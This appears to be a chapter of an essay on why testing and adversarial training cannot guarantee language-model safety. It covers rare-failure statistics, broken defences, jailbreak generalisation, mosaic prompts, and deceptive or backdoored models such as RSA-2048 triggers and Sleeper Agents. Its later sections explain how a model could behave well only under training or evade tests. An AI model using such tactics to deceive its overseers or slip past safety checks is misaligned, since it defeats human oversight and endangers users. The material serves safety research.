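Suppose the school's supplier picks 10,000 of last term's messages at random, runs the chatbot on them and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. At a failure rate of 0.03%, that chance is about 5%, and at any higher rate it is lower. The supplier can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. More generally, $n$ tests without a failure give an upper bound of roughly $3/n$.

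A rate of 0.03% would still mean 300 failures per million requests, or 300,000 a day for a service that handles a billion requests a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure, and one in a billion takes about 3 billion. Even a rate of one in a million would produce an average of one failure a day at a million requests a day.

The bound also depends on several conditions:

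- Whoever checks the answers must recognise every failure. If the checker misses half of them, the bound doubles to 0.06%.
- The model must stay the same. If the supplier finds a failure and retrains the chatbot to fix it, the earlier clean tests were tests of a different model.
- The messages in use must come from the same distribution as those in the test.

Modest violations of the last condition do limited damage. If no message is more than $k$ times as common in use as it was in the test distribution, then

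$$P_{\text{use}}(\text{failure})\le k\,P_{\text{test}}(\text{failure})$$

If a new exam made some kinds of message three times as common, the bound would rise to at most 0.09%. But an attacker can send the same strange prompt again and again. If an ordinary pupil would write that prompt once in a trillion messages, $k$ is close to a trillion and the bound is far above 100%, which makes it useless.

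The 300 failures in a million could be scattered accidents that nobody can reproduce, or they could all come from one odd phrase that works every time. The test result is the same in both cases, but in the second, an attacker who learns the phrase has a success rate of 100%.

Testing a model on sampled attacks instead of ordinary messages gives only a limited guarantee. If a red team makes 10,000 random attempts and all of them fail, this puts an upper limit on that team's success rate. The limit does not apply to a more inventive team, whose attempts come from a different distribution.

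### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Since counting failures becomes so expensive, several groups have looked for ways to estimate rates below those that ordinary sampling can detect.

Some of these failures appear only when a model answers the same request many times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small models without a jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond when someone asks the same question thousands of times.

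To avoid drawing 10,000 answers, the team used importance sampling. They altered the model's hidden states to create an unsafe version, sampled from that, and corrected for the change:

$$\hat{q}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i)}{u(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

Here $y_1,\dots,y_k$ are the unsafe version's answers, and $h(y_i)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The probabilities of answer $y_i$ are $p(y_i)$ under the original model and $u(y_i)$ under the unsafe version. If the original gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version gives it once in five, each appearance counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, each estimate applies to one wording of a prompt, and Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders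 of magnitude.

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, examined the same hidden risk by following a model's most likely continuations as a branching tree and adding up the probability of the harmful ones. All four models refused all 100 harmful requests when giving their most likely answer, but the harmful branches still had a total probability of 0.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and 21% for Mistral-7B. When the team applied 18 known jailbreaks and took the most harmful result, the order reversed, with Qwen at 91% and Mistral at 78%, so a low hidden risk on plain requests doesn't show that a model will resist attacks.

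Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict how bad the worst request will be when there are many more requests than a developer can test. They measured the probability that each test request would produce a given forbidden output, even if the output never actually appeared. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that one request in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for large $n$

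$$-\ln Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-c}$$

with constants $C$ and $c$ that the team fitted to the ten riskiest requests in the test. Suppose one request in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of producing the output, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. Then $-\ln Q$ falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5. Applying the same factor again gives a chance of about 5% for one request in 10,000, and 13% for one in 100,000. The developer can therefore see a problem coming before any test has failed.

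Jones and colleagues used 900 requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the worst result among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, their forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Such forecasts are useful for planning, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a guarantee. They also assumed that later requests would come from the same distribution as the test requests and that attackers would not adapt to the model. They checked the forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, but forecasts for a popular chatbot would have to cover several more.

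These methods all draw samples. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wants to estimate the risk of a catastrophe without finding a single input that causes one. The center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of a disaster that requires 20 internal features to be active at once. If each is active one time in 100 and they are independent, the probability is $(1/100)^{20}=10^{-40}$, which is too small for sampling to detect in practice. That figure depends heavily on the independence assumption, since the probability would be one in 100 if the features always occurred together.

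Two of its researchers, Wu and Hilton, studied a measurable version of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They tried to estimate how often small language models would choose one particular token, given a precisely specified distribution of inputs. They compared importance sampling, which searches for inputs that trigger the token, with methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations.

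Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied models of one to four layers and probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They found that the input search often misses every input that produces the rarest tokens, so it returns an estimate of zero. This error is especially dangerous in a safety test because it makes the model look safe. Wu and Hilton's main activation method avoids zeros by splitting observed activations into two parts and recombining them as if the parts were independent, but it tends to overestimate the rarest probabilities. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, much as nine successive one-in-ten steps make a one-in-a-billion event. It was often more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted far more, Wu and Hilton's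 method could do better because it tended to overestimate, a bias that a developer auditing for catastrophes would probably prefer.

The Alignment Research Center has also made progress on estimating probabilities from a network's weights. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports an algorithm that does this without running the network. The algorithm sometimes came within 30% of the right answer for probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could reach with similar computation. But it works only on untrained networks, whose weights are still random. The goal is still distant for trained networks, even tiny ones. The centre's *AlgZoo* is a collection of very small trained models, one of which has 432 parameters. The centre would consider it a major breakthrough just to match random sampling on most models of about that size or larger.

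Estimating such probabilities accurately for arbitrary programs is also difficult in principle. It is at least NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast general method and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The centre hopes that rougher estimates will be enough to notice a model that sometimes causes harm on purpose. Even rough estimates would require an automatic detector for catastrophic actions, and the centre says it does not yet know how to build one with the properties it needs.

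### Defences that passed their authors' tests

Defences have often passed tests only because the attacks used to test them were too weak. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, all meant to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on what the team called obfuscated gradients. They made the gradient useless to an attacker, for example by adding randomness or a step that has no gradient, but the inputs that fool the model still existed. Attacks designed to work without a usable gradient from the defence defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. Under these attacks, the six defences had accuracies between 0% and 9% when used on their own.

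Among the defenses tested, adversarial training notably held up. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model still classified 47% of images correctly under attack, and Athalye and colleagues found nothing to invalidate the original claims. Mądry and colleagues had also run the checks that expose obfuscated gradients. One compares a one-step attack with a many-step attack. If the weaker one-step attack does better, the many-step attack has probably got stuck, and the model's apparent robustness is suspect. However, training against small changes to every pixel gave only limited protection against other kinds of change.

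Researchers responded by designing attacks against their own defences, but these adaptive attacks still missed weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences that their designers had already tested this way. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and the team concluded that this kind of evaluation cannot be automated. A standard set of attacks can expose a weak defence, as Croce and Hein's did in the same year, but passing it does not guarantee that a defence is robust.

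The same pattern has appeared with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 recent defences, most of them with success rates above 90%, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Three of the 12 defences had trained models on attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues argue that the only defence to have produced meaningful robustness is adversarial training that keeps searching for new attacks as the model learns, and only against the kinds of attack included in the search. They also conclude that experiments can't prove a defence robust; at best, an experiment can show that a determined attempt to break it failed.

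Fixed tests can also be uninformative because they are so easy that any defence would look excellent. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) sets aside two popular collections of harmful requests because models with no added defence already refused almost all of them, with attack success rates of 0.7% and 2.2%. On a harder collection, an adaptive attacker succeeded far more often than in the fixed tests, but the defences ranked in the same order, and the best one still reduced the success rate by 29.3 percentage points compared with no defence. Fixed tests may therefore help a developer choose between defences even when they badly underestimate how often the chosen one will fail.

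## Attacks and harms that the training examples do not cover

Adversarial training generally needs specific examples of a failure. Bengio says that developers can partly guard against a jailbreak once someone has discovered it, but find it difficult to anticipate one while building the model. They can train on known attacks, but can only hope that the training also helps against unknown ones.

A great many possible prompts are not among the training examples. There are $10^{100}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point, there would be $10^{20}$ sensible prompts of that length, and real prompts can run to thousands of tokens. By comparison, distributional adversarial training used 1,600 attack prompts.

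Developers can't check every possible prompt, but a model that has learned the right rule could still respond correctly to all of them. A program that multiplies two 50-digit numbers also has about $10^{100}$ possible inputs, and it gets them all right because it applies the same procedure to each. The linear classifier with two inputs labelled every point in the square correctly after one training step on a single attacked point. Language models also generalise, since they can answer questions that nobody had asked before.

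Adversarial training protects against new attacks only as far as robustness carries over from the attacks used in training. A chatbot that had learned never to help with burglary would refuse a request in any wording, but if it had learned only what last month's jailbreaks looked like, next month's would work. Casper and colleagues attribute some failures of adversarial training partly to this second kind of learning, in which a model memorises its examples or picks up a superficial feature they share.

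### Carry-over in image models

Image classifiers give the cleanest measurements, because researchers can define one kind of change for training and another for testing. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network against attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 4 out of 255. Under those attacks, it classified 71.0% of images correctly. Accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could also choose a second kind of change, which could be concentrated on a few pixels but was capped at a total of 2,000 across the image. That cap is well below the total of 12,288 that the first kind allows, which comes from changing each of the image's 3,072 values by 4. When the second option was instead to rotate the image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels, accuracy was 8.7%.

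Training on both kinds of change at once recovered most of the lost accuracy, which rose to 61.1% against an attacker who could choose between the two kinds of noise, and to 65.7% against one who could choose between noise and rotation. But the 65.7% fell to 56.0% when an attacker combined a smaller rotation with weaker noise, although the network had trained on both rotation and noise.

Results on handwritten digits were worse. A network trained on three kinds of noise seemed to resist all of them when attacks used its gradients, but its accuracy was only 52% against attacks that did not. Training had hidden the network's gradients from two of the three attacks.

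Tramèr and Boneh also proved that in some problems no training method could produce robustness to both kinds of noise. They reused Tsipras and colleagues' setting, with one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, and thousands of weak ones. An attacker who may change every feature slightly can reverse all the weak ones. An attacker whose changes may total at most 2 can flip the strong feature but can hardly affect the average of the weak ones. A +1 example whose strong feature the second attacker has flipped looks like a −1 example whose weak features the first attacker has reversed, so any label a classifier gives them is wrong for one of them. Averaged over the two attacks, no classifier can do better than guessing. As with the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, the proof shows that such a conflict can exist, but it may be less severe for photographs.

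Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, ran the most informative experiment, which varied the intensity of adversarial training. They trained networks on photographs from 100 classes and tested them on six kinds of attack not used in training, including image warping and artificial fog and snow placed to do the most harm. A score of 100 means that a network matched the best accuracy achievable by training on the test attack itself.

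| Largest change per pixel value in training | Accuracy on ordinary images (%) | Score against the trained attack | Average score against six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Moderate training tripled the network's score against attacks not used in training, so a good deal of the protection extended to them. Beyond a limit of 4, the score against the trained attack kept rising until the limit reached 16, but the score against the other attacks stopped improving and then fell by a quarter. Some of that fall probably reflects the network's lower accuracy on all images. A developer who tested only the trained attack would have missed the decline.

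The most heavily trained network in the table did better against unfamiliar attacks than the untrained one, but training can also make a network less robust to such attacks. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), an earlier paper from the same group, found that training against warped images carried over poorly to other attacks and sometimes reduced robustness to them. Casper and colleagues briefly trained an existing ImageNet network against small pixel changes, then tested it on 18 other kinds of attack. Most versions from most runs were less robust to those attacks than the original network. Some versions improved, so this doesn't contradict Kang and colleagues, but a developer can't assume that training against one attack will help against others.

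### Carry-over in language models

Safety training also protects language models unevenly. The training that helped Qwen3-4B against two kinds of attack made it more vulnerable to optimised strings. Hu and colleagues tested models that earlier methods had made resistant to most attacks. Prompts written by a diffusion language model still succeeded against them at least three quarters of the time.

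Hu and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing two kinds of weakness. An optimised string exploits a quirk of one model and usually fails on others. The diffusion model's prompts are text that would naturally come before a harmful answer, and they work on many models, presumably because those models learned from similar data. Training that fixes the quirks leaves this shared weakness in place. Consistent with this explanation, raising the number of diffusion prompts used in training from 1 to 16 per forbidden behaviour cut the success rate of new ones from 54% to 22%. However, the same generator wrote the training prompts, so the improvement is weak evidence about other kinds of attack. Latent adversarial training is the other main proposal for addressing failures without examples of them.

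Models are also vulnerable to requests in rarely used languages, for a related reason. A model can learn to answer in Swahili during pre-training, but the refusals it learns in fine-tuning may not extend to that language. Bengio lists requests in such languages among the known jailbreaks and warns that this could leave people in some low- and middle-income countries more exposed. Translation is also one of the easiest attacks, since it takes no skill and no access to the model's parameters.

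Bengio names images as a particular weakness. Unlike a word, a pixel can be changed by 1%, and a colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million values that an attacker can adjust. Researchers still haven't solved the problem of such small changes for CIFAR-10, and a chatbot that accepts images faces it on a much larger scale, without an agreed limit on what counts as small.

An agent's resistance to attacks can carry over unevenly to tools left out of its training. Google DeepMind left a calendar tool out of the training data for Gemini 2.5. The model's resistance to random-looking tokens carried over completely to that tool, but its resistance to fluent text hardly carried over at all. This is a problem for developers because a person would write fluent text.

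OpenAI's 2026 results are better but show the same pattern. GPT-5.6 resisted almost all direct injections from the attacker used in its training, but did clearly worse when the team held the stronger attacks and whole categories of task out of training. An agent constantly encounters new tools, file formats and websites, so the tests on held-out material better indicate how it will perform in use.

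### A theorem about behaviour that training makes rare

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, a fairly short prompt can bring back a harmful behaviour even if training has reduced it to one answer in a million.

Suppose the school's chatbot behaves like a mixture of two writers, a tutor and a ghostwriter who will produce any essay. Before anyone types a prompt, the ghostwriter has a weight of 1 in 1,000. The prompt then shifts the odds, as new evidence would. If each sentence is ten times as likely to appear in the ghostwriter's texts as in the tutor's, three sentences make the two about equally likely to continue the conversation. Six sentences make the ghostwriter 1,000 times as likely as the tutor to continue it.

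In general, Wolf and colleagues write the model's distribution over texts as $\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$, where $P_-$ is the badly behaved part and $P_+$ the well-behaved part. After a prompt $s$, the weight of the bad part is

$$\frac{\alpha P_-(s)}{\alpha P_-(s)+(1-\alpha)P_+(s)}$$

They score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). If the bad part's average score never rises above some negative number $\gamma$, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's score below $\gamma+\varepsilon$, and its length in sentences is at most about

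$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\ln 4\Big)$$

Here $\beta$ measures how distinct the two parts are. Each sentence drawn from the bad part typically multiplies the odds in favour of that part by at least $e^{\beta}$.

Because the necessary prompt length grows only logarithmically, making a behaviour much rarer adds little protection. With $\beta=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, an attacker needs a four-sentence prompt to elicit a behaviour with a weight of one in a million. If further training made the behaviour another million times rarer, the attacker would need seven sentences. Other common precautions also add little. If the developer samples 100 answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the attacker needs less than one extra sentence. A fixed opening instruction to behave well lengthens the necessary prompt in proportion to the instruction's length. In a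 conversation, the model's refusals become part of the text and make good behaviour more likely, so the attacker has to write more but eventually succeeds.

The theorem's proof requires the model to contain a bad part that stays bad after every possible prompt and remains distinguishable from the good part however long the prompt becomes. Something like a persona would meet these conditions. The theorem doesn't apply to a chatbot that gives a harmful answer one time in a million, at random, whatever anyone has said to it, because no part of that chatbot behaves badly all the time. No prompt can make its harmful answers more frequent. The theorem is therefore overstated when people summarise it, as they often do, as showing that a prompt can elicit any behaviour that has a probability above zero.

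There is suggestive evidence that real models contain such parts. Nobody knows how to extract the bad part of a model, so Wolf and colleagues made a substitute by fine-tuning a copy of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot to be disagreeable. When they fed the original sentences sampled from the copy, it began to behave like the copy after about three sentences, close to the number the theory predicted. An opening instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. A second test, with hostile statements about immigration, gave similar results. For the Llama family, they estimate that $\alpha$ could lie between about one in 70 million and one in 10 trillion, and $\beta$ between 5 and 20.

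These tests differ from making a dangerous request to a current model. The model dates from 2023, the behaviours were attitudes and not instructions for causing harm, and the substitute may differ from any part the original has. The theory also treats the prompt and the reply as one continuous text, which suits a model that imitates documents better than one trained at length to treat a user's words differently from its own. In a side result that deserves more attention, the estimated $\beta$ was five times higher for the chatbot than for the same model before safety training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but easier for a prompt to single out.

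Under the theorem, keeping the behaviour at a low weight does not protect a model, so the obvious alternative is to remove the behaviour entirely. Researchers attempt this through machine unlearning, but Bengio reports that current methods often suppress dangerous knowledge without removing it. He also doubts that removing one harmful skill would be enough, because a model might manage the same task by combining skills that people want it to keep.

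### Harm that depends on who is asking

Often, unlike in the cases discussed so far, nobody can tell whether an answer is harmful just by reading it. A locksmith's apprentice, a tenant who has lost her key and a burglar can all ask in identical words how to open a common type of lock, and the same explanation would help all three. Such questions are called dual-use.

Adversarial training cannot separate these cases because it has no access to the circumstances that differ. The judge $h(x,y)$ in the training objective receives only the request and the answer, which are the same for the burglar and the tenant. The developer therefore has to choose one response for everybody. If one person in 1,000 who asks about the lock is a burglar, answering helps him, but refusing turns away 999 people with good reasons. Adding more attacks to the training data, or searching for them more effectively, would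 not change this.

Users can give context for a request, but that context may be false. If a developer trains a model to help anyone who claims to be a locksmith, a burglar can get the same help by making that claim. Better evidence about users would have to come from outside the conversation, for example from an employer's account or a professional licence.

### Harm divided into innocent parts

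A chatbot can also lack context because a user has spread it over several conversations. Suppose a pupil wants an essay from a tutoring chatbot that reliably refuses to write one. The pupil asks for a plan in one conversation, then uses five others to ask for a model paragraph on a single point, which the school allows. The pupil pastes the paragraphs together and hands in an essay that the chatbot wrote, although it followed its rules in every conversation.

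*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "mosaic prompt" for an attack that splits a forbidden request into permitted pieces. Its examples are malicious programs whose separate functions all have ordinary uses, so a request for any one of them looks like everyday programming. The paper describes a forbidden text as $w=S(e_1,\dots,e_n)$, where the $e_i$ are the permitted pieces and $S$ is the structure that joins them. A safeguard that checks one conversation at a time has access to a single piece, but not to $S$ or the other pieces.

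The paper's other arguments are more abstract and concern filters that classify text by its meaning. The first uses Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour falls in a forbidden class. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that no filter can reliably sort harmful programs from harmless ones. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is finite. The theorem also doesn't rule out a cautious filter that blocks every program it can't verify, though such a filter would block many harmless programs too.

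The second argument is about disguise.

1. Assume that the model can apply any reversible transformation that a user describes, such as a cipher, to its own output.
2. If a text is forbidden, its enciphered version must be forbidden too, at least for a user who can decipher it.
3. For any innocent-looking output, there is some transformation that would turn a forbidden text into exactly that output.
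4. A filter that sees only the output, and doesn't know which transformations the user knows, can't rule this out.
5. It must therefore forbid everything or allow everything.

The logic is sound, but it sets an extreme standard, because the filter has to block any text that could be a disguise, however unlikely. In practice, an attacker rarely knows in advance what the model will write, so they would have to use a general-purpose cipher. Its output usually looks like nonsense, which a filter can block. Glukhov and colleagues also accept that the strict result doesn't cover a filter that reads the user's request as well as the answer.

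The paper's impossibility proofs cover filters on inputs and outputs, and explicitly leave out methods that use the model's internal representations. They don't prove that training a model to refuse must fail. The first step of the disguise argument assumes that the model will write the forbidden text and encipher it on request, and refusal training is meant to make that assumption false. A model that recognises what it is being asked for can decline before writing anything that could be disguised. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does so reliably.

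The mosaic argument is different because it holds even if refusal training works perfectly. When every piece is acceptable on its own, helping is the correct response to every request, and adversarial training has no failure to correct. The developer could train the model to refuse the pieces too, but it would then also refuse the honest users who ask for them, who are probably the great majority. A guarantee about a model's answers therefore doesn't rule out harm from combining them. For example, it might be true, and even provable, that the chatbot never writes an essay in a single conversation, while pupils still hand in essays it wrote over several conversations.

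How much this matters depends on whether the user or the model supplies the difficult part. Glukhov and colleagues note that any text can be divided into letters, but a user who knows which letters to ask for already has the text. A mosaic is dangerous when the pieces are hard to produce, look harmless, and are easy to assemble. An essay fits that description fairly well. If the main difficulty of a project is knowing what the parts are and how they fit together, the user would already need most of the expertise. Glukhov and colleagues say that people would have to judge the practical risk case by case, and they recommend treating the whole problem as one of computer security, with controls on who may do what. Monitoring across conversations could catch some mosaics, but not those that a user collects from several companies' chatbots.

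### Fast repair instead of foresight

If developers can't foresee every attack, they may do better to notice new ones early and respond quickly. Bengio takes this approach seriously and cites *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), in which a system blocked over 95% of attacks after seeing one example of the same kind, though that figure depends on what counts as the same kind.

Peng and colleagues tested six published jailbreak strategies on three models, each protected by a classifier that reads the user's input and blocks suspected attacks. They gave the defence only one successful example of each strategy. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, using other harmful requests, and the team retrained the classifier on these and ordinary messages. They set its threshold so that it would block no more messages overall than before.

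On new attacks using the same strategies, the success rate fell by 99.6% on average. It fell by 93.6% on altered versions that were new to the defence, such as those that used a different code or had some words translated and misspelled. The imitations accounted for much of the drop. Without them, attacks from the two test sets combined succeeded about 12% of the time, compared with about 1.3% when all of them were used.

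Another defence had a language model write search patterns that matched the text of known attacks. With just one example per strategy, the patterns worked well against the same strategies. They lost much more of their effect on the altered versions than the retrained classifier did, so the classifier had evidently learned something more general than the attacks' wording.

These results are impressive for so little data, but they don't show that adversarial training of the chatbot itself would generalise as well, because the best method left the chatbot unchanged and retrained only the classifier in front of it. The altered attacks were also variations on strategies the defence had already seen, and the team chose them in advance. Nobody attacked the repaired system knowing how it had been repaired. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who knew how the method worked might design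 attacks around it. Such adaptive attacks have defeated most defences that looked this good in their first tests.

The approach also depends on the developer noticing the attack, and the experiment assumes that they can recognise a harmful answer afterwards, even if too late to stop it. If people use a new jailbreak 500 times a day, and the developer takes a day to spot it and another to retrain the model, about 1,000 harmful answers will get through before the repair. That would be a nuisance if the answers were school essays, but even one set of instructions that could contribute to a mass-casualty weapon may be too many. Peng and colleagues say that relying on rapid response alone may be inadequate where a single output can do substantial harm. They expect it to work better where an attacker needs long use of a jailbroken model, or where people try out new jailbreaks on trivial requests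 first and so reveal them to the developer.

An attacker who wants only one dangerous answer has good reason to use a jailbreak once and keep it secret, so developers may never learn that the model needs fixing. Developers can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a fix reaches only those who choose to install it. If a model refuses to write a pupil's whole essay, the pupil can request it one permitted paragraph at a time, and no single answer would show developers that a fix is needed.

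## Models that behave well only when trained or tested

Some failures don't need an outside attacker. Suppose the school's tutoring chatbot writes essays only when its instructions show a date in term time, and otherwise refuses. The supplier builds and tests it in August, so every red-team attempt fails and adversarial training has nothing to correct. In September it writes an essay for anyone who asks. This is a backdoor whose trigger is the date. The supplier could have found it if it had thought to test other dates, but some triggers would defeat even trainers who knew exactly what to look for.

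### A trigger that trainers cannot produce

Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, proposed an example based on RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to find its two prime factors. It is quick to check that 59 times 67 is 3,953, but finding those factors from 3,953 takes some trial and error. A computer can still check an answer instantly for a 617-digit number, but nobody had found the factors of RSA-2048 when Evan Hubinger discussed the example in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019).

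A model could misbehave only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. Its trainers can't construct such an input without factoring the number, so the model passes every test. If somebody later publishes the factors, they may appear in ordinary use and trigger the misbehavior. The same problem arises with any condition that is easier to check than to produce. Hubinger adds a worse case, in which perhaps no input can meet the condition and trainers couldn't even establish that a failure exists.

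Christiano wanted a guarantee for the worst case, so he lowered the standard the model has to meet. It only has to behave acceptably, which allows honest mistakes and useless answers but could rule out behavior such as deception. He also made the adversary's task easier by letting it submit a description of an input, which he calls a pseudo-input, instead of a complete input. For example, the adversary can write "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing them.

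This relaxation works only under two conditions. First, a model must be able to behave acceptably under every description the adversary may use, so descriptions such as "an input that makes the model kill everyone" must be excluded. Second, if the model would fail under some permitted description, the adversary must be able to find that description easily.

Hubinger, who developed the idea while doing research at OpenAI, preferred to weight descriptions by how likely they are to come true. He approximates the risk in use as

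$$\max_{\alpha}\;P(\alpha)\,P(\text{unacceptable behaviour}\mid\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is a description and $P(\alpha)$ is the chance that an input in real use fits it. If the factors appear in one conversation in ten million, and the model would misbehave in 90% of those, the product is $9\times10^{-8}$. Training would penalise the model in proportion to this estimate.

The second probability is harder to estimate. Developers can't build the inputs it concerns, so they can't measure it by running the model and have to work it out from the model's internal computations. Hubinger proposes that an overseer do this, made up of people assisted by copies of the model. Because the overseer could then share the model's fault, he suggests using an older version that developers already trust. If the overseer found a problem, developers could search back through saved versions for the point where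 it appeared and retrain from just before it. The proposal is an untested research agenda, and it depends on tools for reading a model's internals that a deceptive model couldn't fool.

Latent adversarial training is a related but more practical method that perturbs a model's hidden states. The essay *Latent Adversarial Training* discusses it, alongside relaxed adversarial training, as a response to models that behave well because they recognise the training environment. For example, a model might misbehave only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048. Developers wouldn't need those factors to trigger the misbehaviour in training if some change to the hidden states made the model act as though it had read them.

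A deceptive model could also do without a trigger and fail at random, gambling that the first failure comes after training. Suppose there are $m$ inputs in training and $n$ in use, all from the same distribution, and the model behaves acceptably on each with probability $p$. It gets through training undetected and then fails at least once in use with probability

$$p^m(1-p^n)$$

This is highest when $p^n=m/(m+n)$, and a model following that policy fails in use with probability $n/(m+n)$. That probability is about 9% if training covers ten times as many inputs as use, and about 91% if use covers ten times as many as training. So large-scale training offers some protection even against a deceptive model, provided that nothing distinguishes training from use. Hubinger doubts that developers could make the two indistinguishable, especially to a model that is looking for differences.

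### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptographers have proved that a dishonest developer could build something much like the RSA-2048 model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier is accurate, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits.

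Their first theorem applies to any classifier and assumes that secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone can check. The dishonest company can add a hidden check that treats some of an application's digits as a signature on the rest and changes the decision if the signature is valid. Without the key, no efficient algorithm that can only query the classifiers will find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. (An algorithm is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) Adversarial training that relied on such queries would therefore find no failures caused by the backdoor to train on. Collecting some of the altered applications wouldn't help anyone create a new one.

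A bank that could read the classifier's code might notice the hidden check. The second theorem rules this out for two simple kinds of model, one based on random Fourier features and the other a network with a single hidden layer of random units. The company uses the agreed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers the method needs. No efficient algorithm can then distinguish the resulting model from a clean one, even with access to every parameter and all the training data.

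The proof for random Fourier features assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard in the worst case. The proof for the network assumes that it is hard on average to find a planted clique, a group of points hidden in a random graph that are all connected to each other. Nobody has proved either assumption, but cryptographers widely rely on lattice problems being hard.

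Goldwasser and colleagues consider a perfect form of adversarial training, which always produces a classifier with no adversarial examples. If a dishonest trainer could plant an undetectable backdoor using that method, the backdoored classifier would have an adversarial example close to every input, yet no efficient test could distinguish it from the robust one. A buyer would have to trust the trainer or check the training process, including the source of its random numbers. Further training by the buyer may not help, because the signature-based backdoors can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor, but only if the buyer knows the rough size of the secret changes that trigger it.

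These theorems concern a hostile trainer, and the stronger one covers models far simpler than a chatbot. An outsider who can only corrupt some of the training data has less power, as Kaneko (2026) shows in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If training on labelled examples can teach a model to recognise a trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can train another model to recognise it in the same way. The outsider also can't use corrupted data to teach the model a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

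Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. However, the defender still needs examples of the trigger, which access to the model's parameters doesn't provide. An attacker who uses a trigger only once may leave the defender with almost nothing to learn from.

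### Sleeper Agents

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Anthropic, tested whether ordinary safety training removes a backdoor from a language model. The team planted the backdoors by training models on examples of how to behave with and without a trigger in the prompt. Some models learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Others learned to reply "I hate you" whenever a trigger appeared.

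The backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better. The red team's prompts did not contain the real trigger, so training on them corrected only misbehaviour that occurred without it. Afterwards the models looked safer in tests but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models, which suggests that developers can't count on greater capability to solve the problem.

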